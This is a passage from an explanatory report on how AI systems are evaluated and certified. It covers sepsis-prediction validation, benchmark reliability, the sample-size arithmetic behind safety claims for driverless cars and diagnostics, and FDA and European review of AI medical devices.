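A model can also appear to predict sepsis by picking up signs that doctors already suspect it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's model for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using records of about 77,000 adults in hospital. According to figures quoted by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing, when the test included only predictions made before treatment began. Epic replied that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and reported benefits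 for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's).

The second version does much better on this test, but the result depends on which action marks the doctor's suspicion. Wong and colleagues used the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) and found a drop of only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 for predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures, but a large drop for those made before the first lactate order.

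Finally, an easy patient sample raises the score. About 68% of the encounters in Massachusetts were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from very sick patients, and the AUROC was much lower among admitted patients. Excluding patients can affect the score just as much. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Results also vary by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the first version at nine hospitals in one earlier study, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

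None of these figures shows that the alerts help. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible improvement in patient outcomes with Epic's model. The study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts and found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. However, it identified sepsis patients by billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis tend to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the second version ranks patients by risk fairly well, usually some hours before they meet the Sepsis-3 criteria.

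### Getting the same result again

A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result when it tests the same system again. Driving tests on public roads are far from repeatable, because traffic and weather never recur exactly and a second 50,000 miles would contain different hazards. Tests of language models can be hard to repeat even in a laboratory, because the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

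*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The Google researchers put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, the same five models would get a whole family right 85.8% of the time, with four tries at each of its four questions.

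If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its single-try score is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those runs avoid the wrong answer, so the chance of four correct answers is 33%. Over a whole family, a model needs 16 correct answers. A model with 97% accuracy would manage this about 61% of the time (0.97^16) if it made its mistakes at random. The best models do far better, which means that their errors cluster on particular questions. This is useful to an assessor because developers can look for faults that cluster. Vision faults accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

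These percentages do not apply to a bank or a clinic. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the set over-represents weak spots. A language model also graded the answers. A check of those it marked wrong found few mistakes, but could not catch wrong answers it had marked as right. The method does carry over to other settings, and an assessor who will rely on a system thousands of times a day should ask for the all-correct figure along with the average.

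Reproducibility means that a different laboratory following the same written method gets the same result. Published evaluations of Epic's first sepsis model did not meet this requirement, with one team reporting an AUROC of 0.63 and another 0.83. The second team used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and studied different patients, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap. A shared protocol would have removed at least the difference in definitions.

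Laboratories can differ in more ways when they test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Many of these tests use a language model to play the customer. Caban (2026) reports in *Measurement Without Validity* that swapping one simulated customer for another changed an agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to nine percentage points. In another test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

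People or models then have to judge whether the agent succeeded, and they may disagree. The percentage of cases they agree on is a poor measure of this, because some agreement happens by chance. If 95% of an agent's actions are safe, two raters who each wrote "safe" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of the actions. Statisticians therefore use measures that correct for chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such measure. In one study that did, agreement between two human graders was 0.835, while agreement between either of them and an automatic grader that searched for expected words was only 0.049.

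Caban also concludes that about 80% of the papers used a missing, incomplete or unsuitable measure, but this figure is less certain. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and the estimates from the four raters who classified them (himself and three language models) ranged from 61% to 84%. For scores used to decide deployment or legal compliance, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between raters. That is a sensible minimum for consistency, but it doesn't guarantee validity, since raters can agree perfectly about a conversation that no real customer would have had.

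Other laboratories need to see a test to reproduce its results, but once the questions are public, developers can train on them and raise their scores without any real improvement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends publishing the procedures while protecting the questions. Kelly and colleagues did roughly this, releasing 112 questions and holding back 432.

### Weak constructs in language-model benchmarks

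A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is often named after a broader quality than its tasks can measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Almost all had a weakness at some step between naming a quality and drawing a conclusion about it. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

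Developers often chose questions for convenience. Some 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available data, and 38% reused material such as human exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is a poor predictor of how a model will handle the awkward numbers in, say, a set of company accounts. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, readers cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Just over half of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

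The review also discloses a reliability problem. Two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, well below the minimum Caban proposes. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the error in the 16% figure would have to be very large for statistical practice to be good. The review's eight recommendations are mostly uncontroversial. They include precisely defining the quality to be measured, not testing anything else by accident, and sampling tasks properly. A regulator could ask for all of this before accepting a benchmark score as evidence.

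### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document for this purpose called a Validity Case. An institution would write one for each claim about people that supports an important decision. It would answer seven questions. Four concern the evidence: what exactly the claim is, whether the data support that meaning, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies to these people in this setting. The other three concern its use: how much reliance the evidence justifies, who must answer a challenge, and what changes would require a new assessment.

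An assessor would then reach one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but there is too little evidence for it, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or refrain from it. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the institution may rely on the system for that use alone. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its reliance and review past decisions. An assessor would probably permit the second version of Epic's model for a limited use, as a prompt for a nurse to look at a patient in a health system that has checked the model locally, but would require better evidence for the claim that it saves lives.

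One objection is that this adds paperwork without setting a threshold. Companies already write risk files and technical documentation, and a skilled author can make almost any system look well supported. Mukundan and colleagues partly agree, writing that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, that reviewers need expertise and independence, and that no single accuracy threshold could establish validity for every use.

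The sepsis model suggests that a threshold can do worse without a case for the test's validity. If a regulator had required an AUROC of at least 0.75, Epic's first version would have passed on the company's own figures. The labels were faulty, and an assessor would have found this quickly by asking how Epic had dated the start of sepsis.

The objection is stronger when the evidence is sound but someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough. At the alert level that best balances missed cases against false alarms, staff using the second version must assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. A busy ward might find that acceptable or unworkable, and the seven questions don't settle which, so two assessors could read the same validity case and disagree. Mukundan and colleagues recommend setting the standard of evidence before testing where feasible, as the retinal researchers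 did with their pass marks. A validity case that had to state and justify a pass mark would be much harder to dismiss as paperwork. Mukundan and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether assessors would then reach consistent findings.

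## How much testing is needed to support a safety claim

A valid test with a well-chosen pass mark can still be too short to prove much. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be, and assessors can calculate it before testing starts. A few hundred trials are enough for errors that occur about once in 100 uses, but showing that road deaths are rare enough would take a company years of testing before launching a product.

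### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

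(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Supporting a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. When the limit p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the assessor needs about 3/p trials. In that many trials, a system exactly at the limit would fail three times on average and have only about a 5% chance of not failing at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

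A test with 95% confidence would wrongly pass a system at the limit one time in 20. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how many unsafe systems come up for testing.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to software that reads critical fields in financial documents, with 2,995 error-free fields as an illustration. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts for testing whether language models give harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, that is enough to support a limit of one in 100, which requires 299 prompts. However, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

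A test can continue after a failure, but it then needs more trials. To show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%, an assessor needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control software trained by trial and error.

Zero-failure tests also often reject good systems. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, a system that fails once in 2,000 has half the permitted failure rate, yet it would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 uses. A company that expects its system to be only slightly better than the limit should therefore plan a longer test that allows some failures.

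### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

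Developers need more test miles because real cars will have some fatal crashes and because most developers want to claim that their cars are safer than human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence.

| What the driving must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
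| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

About 5 billion miles are enough if the developer accepts a 50% chance of missing a real 20% improvement in the death rate. An 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same fleet. These numbers are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the rate for human drivers as known exactly. That rate changes from year to year, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

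California's minimum of 50,000 test miles looks very small by comparison. If a car drove all of them without a crash, that would support a claim that it crashes at most once per 16,700 miles, which is about 30 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers.

Fleets have grown far beyond the 100 cars in the 2016 calculation. Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These miles can support a decision to expand a driverless service, but they come too late to support the decision to start one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain at launch.

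### Patients with the disease

A diagnostic test usually makes some mistakes, so researchers estimate its error rate instead of trying to show that it has none. The number of true cases they need for a sensitivity S, with a margin of L on either side at 95% confidence, is:

cases = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / L²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points requires 139 people with the disease. Researchers rarely know in advance who has it, so if 5% of recruits do, they need to recruit about 2,780 people. Measuring specificity takes far fewer recruits, because 95% of them don't have the disease.

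*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) notes that halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. It also cites a survey of 40 diagnostic studies published in five leading eye journals in 2005, only one of which reported calculating a sample size before starting. The formula is an approximation, and it gives slightly too small a sample for accurate tests. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) uses exact intervals and finds that 395 people are needed when 40% have the disease, which means 158 cases instead of 139.

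The retinal trial by Abràmoff and colleagues had 198 cases, more than this minimum, but the lower end of its confidence interval for sensitivity was still below the pass mark. With the same measured sensitivity, the trial would have needed close to 900 cases to raise the lower end to that mark.

Each subgroup that a company reports separately needs its own 139 cases, so separate figures for men and women take about 5,560 people at 5% prevalence. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients and has the disease at the same rate, ordinary recruitment would have to reach 27,800 people to find enough cases in it, so it is usually cheaper to recruit extra people from that group. Even with 139 cases in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about seven points, so a gap of five points could easily be due to chance. A trial large enough to support an overall claim may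 therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the software works equally well for everyone.

### What breaks the arithmetic

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. If an assessor asks a system ten questions 300 times each, and it always answers the same question the same way, the 3,000 results contain only ten independent ones. Ten successes support a failure rate below 26%, whereas 3,000 independent successes would support one below 0.1%. Loan defaults also aren't independent, because they cluster in recessions, so a bank that back-tests a model on loans from one good year has less evidence than the number of loans suggests.

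Hidden causes can also make failures coincide. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose the agent has a one in 100 chance of completing each of two steps. If the chances are independent, it completes both on the first try once in 10,000 attempts. If a single hidden condition decides both steps, it does so once in 100 attempts. Testing each step separately would give the same results in either case.

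The amount of testing needed also depends on how many attempts the agent can make in real use. In another of their examples, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results are enough to show that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

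A failure rate measured on an unrepresentative sample of tests can be precise but wrong for the conditions of actual use. Suppose a car fails on 0.1% of dry trips and 1% of wet ones. If 10% of the test trips are wet, the overall failure rate is 0.19%, but in a city where 30% of trips are wet it would be 0.37%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes correcting for this by sorting the test cases into classes and reweighting each class by how often it should occur in use. This requires enough tests in every class. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a count of crashes is also not an estimate of risk until someone defines the exposure, such as the miles driven.

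If a developer changes the software during a test, the earlier results come from a system that is no longer in use. The developer can count them only with a good argument that the change could not have made failures more likely. This problem is minor in a trial of 900 patients, where the company can freeze the software, but serious in a 12.5-year test of a driving system, which no developer would leave unchanged for so long.

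A company can also repeat a test until it passes. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. The same is true if the company tests 14 slightly different versions and reports the best one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a pass rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration. An assessor can require the company to register every attempt in advance, or use bounds that remain valid however often someone checks the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses such bounds, which are somewhat wider.

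Making many claims at once creates the same danger. The financial document paper suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the claims. With ten claims that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, each gets 0.5%, and the number of trials each needs without a failure rises from 2,995 to 5,296.

Rare, severe failures are the hardest to rule out. A simple count treats a scraped bumper and a death as one failure each, so a system with few failures can still carry an unacceptable risk of death. Testing for severe failures separately may take too many runs to be practical. For a limit of one failure in a billion, a common target in aviation, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calls for roughly three billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof rules out failure in all but a thousandth of the situations that arise in use, three million such runs on the remaining situations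 are enough. However, exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons, and the networks in cars are much larger.

### Testing hard situations more often

Most miles are uneventful and reveal little about a driving system. Importance sampling is a way to spend more of the test on dangerous situations and then correct for having done so. The tester draws situations x from an artificial distribution q(x), in which dangerous ones are common, instead of the natural distribution P(x). Each result then receives a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities:

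estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in test i and 0 if it does not.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the system crashes only on those trips. The tester simulates 1,000 trips, with a cut-in on half of them, and the system crashes ten times. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two crashes per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 trips to produce one crash.

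*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to whole streets of simulated traffic. At each moment, a program looks for the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash, based on how often drivers make a given manoeuvre and how dangerous it would be. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other vehicles behave normally. The weight for a trip is the product of the probability ratios at every step.

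In Part II (2026), Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track at the University of Michigan. They estimated about one crash per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers fixed it. The test shows that the method can find unknown faults. It is weak evidence that the method is efficient, because a system that crashes this often would have crashed several times in a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation, and a system close to human performance would be much harder to test.

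The answer also depends on P(x), the model of what happens on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins occur on one trip in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the true crash rate in the earlier example is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) gives a realistic example. A simulation that modelled variation in driving behaviour with a bell curve produced significantly too few crashes, while a distribution with more extreme behaviour matched the real rate.

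Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. They had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics, so the agreement is not an independent test. They also gave the driving system the true positions of nearby vehicles instead of making it find them with its own sensors. The system's estimated crash rate therefore excludes all crashes that would start with failures to detect something.

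### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose basing a legal certificate on calculations of this kind. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, that the system must cope with. For a braking system that looks for pedestrians, ε might include glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The developer would then test the system without needing access to its internal workings, and would receive a certificate only if an upper bound on the system's failure rate was no higher than δ.

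The test starts with a random sample of images that the system has classified correctly. For each image, the tester creates many altered versions within ε and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester can use that distribution to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester then averages the estimates over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

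The resulting certificate covers less than its name suggests because the test starts from correct answers. If the system misses a pedestrian in a clear image, the test does not count that error. A similar test of a loan-scoring model could show that small changes in an applicant's data rarely alter the decision, but not that the model predicts defaults well. Levy and Perl also exclude fairness, deliberate attacks and conditions outside ε.

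The most doubtful assumption is that the scores are normally distributed. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail a normality check when the altered inputs contain typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. One of their remedies is to certify the model against a different kind of variation, such as replacing words with similar ones. The resulting guarantee doesn't cover typing errors, which real users will still make.

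In one such case, the method's estimate of 94.44% was close to the true figure of 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than the limit in Levy and Perl's own example, a braking system that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They give no measured result or sample size for this system. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require more than two quintillion (2 × 10^18) images. A limit of one in 1,000 images is far more realistic and would require about 2.3 million. The braking limit is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a probability per altered image, so an assessor would need another model to connect them.

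The proposal is more persuasive about who should choose the limit. EU providers and American banks now mostly choose their own, but Levy and Perl want a public authority to set δ openly before testing, much as governments set speed limits knowing that some people will still die at legal speeds. Outsiders could then challenge the number, and another laboratory could repeat the test against it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that many new uses of AI have neither an accident record nor any public agreement from which to derive the number. The authority would also have to choose a testable limit. If it copied one in a billion from aviation, developers could show that they met it only by relying on the far end of an assumed curve, where they have almost no data.

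## Testing AI medical devices before approval

The FDA can discuss a pass mark with a device maker before a trial begins, as it did for the retinal software IDx-DR. The evidence it requires depends on how dangerous the device could be and whether a similar one is already on sale. Some AI devices have therefore reached patients after a trial in ordinary clinics, and others after a test on stored images.

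### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an eye clinic's examination chair and letter chart are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and their makers need not notify the FDA before selling them. Retinal cameras and retinal diagnostic software are in Class II, for moderate-risk devices. Class III is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers.

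Most Class II devices that need a review go through the 510(k) route. The maker chooses a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The predicate need not use AI, but it must have the same intended use as the new device. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The law requires clinical data only if the FDA considers them necessary, so laboratory tests are sometimes enough.

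If a new type of device has no predicate and its risks are low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency grants the request if general controls (rules for all devices), alone or with special controls (rules for that type), give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

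The maker of a Class III device usually needs premarket approval, which means showing that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials, rather than relying on a comparison with an older product. According to government estimates cited by the National Academies, 1% of devices came through premarket approval between 2003 and 2007, 31% came through 510(k), and most of the rest were exempt from review. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route.

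It is still unclear when a 510(k) application needs a clinical study. The FDA has issued draft guidance on the question, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still described the topic as "under construction".

### The FDA's advice on performance testing

The FDA's most detailed guidance on testing AI devices is a draft from January 2025. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026 and a top priority for fiscal 2027. It had not issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind device makers, who could use any other method that satisfies the law. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI and released a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026).

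The FDA advises makers to keep test data away from the people who develop the model and, in general, to collect the data at different sites. This makes it harder for a model to pass by relying on cues specific to one hospital. The agency suggests at least three clinical sites in different parts of the United States. It may also want a larger share of American patients than it would for a conventional device, because a model may be more sensitive to differences in patients and medical practice between countries.

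The manufacturer should write its study plan, including the pass marks and the clinical reasons for them, before the study starts. The whole confidence interval for a device's result should normally meet the pass mark, since a single estimate ignores sampling error. The experts who supply the reference diagnosis should not see the device's answers, and the developers should not see the test data. If the manufacturer plans to sell a different version of the model from the one it tested, it should explain how the differences could affect safety.

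A device can perform well on average but poorly in one group. The FDA therefore wants separate results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and also by clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. A group has to be large enough for a proper statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients. This keeps trials affordable but makes subgroup results imprecise.

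Many devices advise a doctor, who makes the decision. For these devices, the accuracy of the doctor and the software together matters more than the accuracy of the software alone, because doctors may ignore good advice or harm patients by following bad advice. Makers of imaging software usually measure this combined accuracy with a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without the software. For an autonomous device such as IDx-DR, the test has to measure the software's own accuracy, because no doctor checks its answers before the patient gets a result.

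Software that rejects poor-quality images can look more accurate than it is. Those images may come from the patients who are hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out could raise the score.

Usability tests show whether the intended users receive, understand and apply the device's results correctly. Displays meant to explain a model's answer need testing too, because a badly designed one can mislead the user. The FDA also suggests that makers add a model card to the public summary of their application. The card briefly describes the model, its data, its performance and its limitations. The format is optional. A hospital could use the card to check whether the test patients resembled its own.

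### The IDx-DR trial

The IDx-DR trial, which recruited patients from January to July 2017, already followed much of this advice. IDx, the company that made the software, paid for the study, so an outside firm locked the software and denied IDx access to both the software and the results until the data were final. Another firm managed the data and audited the ten clinics. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded each patient's photographs without seeing the software's output, and the majority decided the grade. The clinic staff who took the photographs for the software had never photographed an eye before.

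Of the 900 people who enrolled, Abràmoff and colleagues could analyse 819. Of the other 81, 40 had no complete expert grading and 33 had images that the software rejected as too poor. Ten of those 33 had more than mild disease, and counting them as missed cases would have lowered sensitivity from 87% to 83%. That is a harsh way to count them, since clinic staff would at least know that these patients had no result. When the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a complete grading, sensitivity was 81% and specificity was 90%.

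To pass the formal statistical test, the software had to show that its sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%. These thresholds were lower than the 85% and 82.5% the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The software passed, with lower confidence limits of 81.1% for sensitivity and 86.5% for specificity. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software finds at least four in five cases, but weaker evidence that it finds 85% of them.

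The software was better at finding the most dangerous cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. But it missed three of the 19 people in whom a separate scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity by age, sex, race, ethnicity or clinic. With 198 cases in total, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Only 12 of the 819 people were Asian, far too few to show how well the software works for Asian patients.

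The trial measured agreement with expert graders but did not follow patients to see whether more of them received treatment or kept their sight. This gap is fairly small for this disease, because doctors already knew that early detection and treatment reduce vision loss.

### Special controls and later devices

The special controls that the FDA created with the De Novo grant apply to every later product of the same type. The maker must report sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) and negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who do not). It must also measure how much the results vary with the camera and the person using it, provide a training programme, and test whether the training works. If it uses several images from one patient, it cannot simply treat them as independent.

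AEYE-DS, a later product made by AEYE Health, needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of it. To measure variation, three novices photographed each of about 20 patients, using two cameras of the same type. Results from the same operator agreed more than 99% of the time. Results from different operators agreed 98% of the time with a desktop camera and 95% with a handheld one. Each usability study tested about 15 novices after a standard training session.

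The first AEYE-DS study used the same model of camera as the IDx-DR trial. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report percentages that imply 57 people in the analysis had the disease.

| | IDx-DR trial | First AEYE-DS study |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 198 | 57 |
| Sensitivity to beat | 75% | 82% |
| Measured sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) |
| Specificity to beat | 77.5% | 87% |
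| Measured specificity (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7%) |
| Flagged patients who had the disease | 73% | 60% |
| Patients who needed drops to widen the pupil | 24% | 12% |

AEYE-DS had to exceed higher thresholds than IDx-DR. Its measured sensitivity was almost six percentage points higher, but the confidence intervals overlap and the patients were different, so the two studies cannot show which product is better. A smaller share of the patients AEYE-DS flagged had the disease, mainly because the disease was about half as common in its study.

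The evidence for AEYE-DS is good but slightly less extensive than it looks. The paper's title refers to more than 1,200 patients, but the 317 people in the second study had already taken part in the first, so the three studies included about 880 different people. Several of the researchers work for the company.

FDA's *TPLC*, a public database of device records, lists five clearances of later products or versions in this class, from three companies. The FDA cleared EyeArt, made by one of these companies, Eyenuk, in August 2020, according to Innolitics' *K200667* (2020). All five followed the 510(k) route, so the makers did not need to file a new De Novo request but still had to meet the special controls.

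Makers sometimes run a new trial for a 510(k) clearance. Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, ran another study at eight primary care sites in 2023 when it adapted its software to a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that the new camera took one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. The researchers describe the study as preregistered, but they registered the plan 26 days after enrolment began. The version of IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in June 2021, by contrast, relied on the original trial.

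The FDA has created controls for other kinds of software in the same way. On 30 November 2026 it published final orders for two more types, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One type analyses pictures from a swallowed camera capsule, and its controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. The other predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue. Both classifications had applied since December 2023, almost three years before the orders were published.

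### Review in Europe and the UK

European device law sets general requirements for safety and performance, with no special controls for retinal software. The maker must support its claims with a clinical evaluation, which can use data from its own studies, published research or, under strict conditions, an equivalent device. A notified body then judges whether the evidence is sufficient for the intended use.

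Because the requirements are general, a notified body can adapt them to an unusual product without waiting for a new legal category. But two notified bodies could also accept different evidence for very similar software. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. The FDA publishes summaries for most of the devices it clears, so most surveys of the evidence concern American decisions.

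In 2024 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, to try to develop test methods with companies. Makers and officials use it to try out forms of evidence on real products. The pilot worked with a handful of products on problems such as checking a model's explanations and catching false statements in generated text. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product. A pilot this small can reveal that makers have no workable way to meet a requirement, but it cannot show whether changing the requirement would keep more unsafe devices off the market.

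### How strong the evidence is

The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year, according to a company press release, PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). Most did not have a trial like IDx-DR's.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices. For 126, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals have already collected. Ninety-three devices had no public report of testing at more than one site. All 130 devices predate the 2025 draft guidance, which suggests at least three sites.

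*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, covered 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). The researchers classed 148 devices as having prospective validation, in which the study is planned before the data are collected, and found randomised trials for only 22. The share with prospective evidence is much higher than in the earlier survey, but the two surveys covered different devices and classified studies differently, so this does not establish that testing improved.

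Both surveys probably understate the evidence the FDA saw, because manufacturers can submit confidential data that never appear in a public summary. Those data are little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device, because the hospital cannot see them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. The most frequent causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study might reveal.

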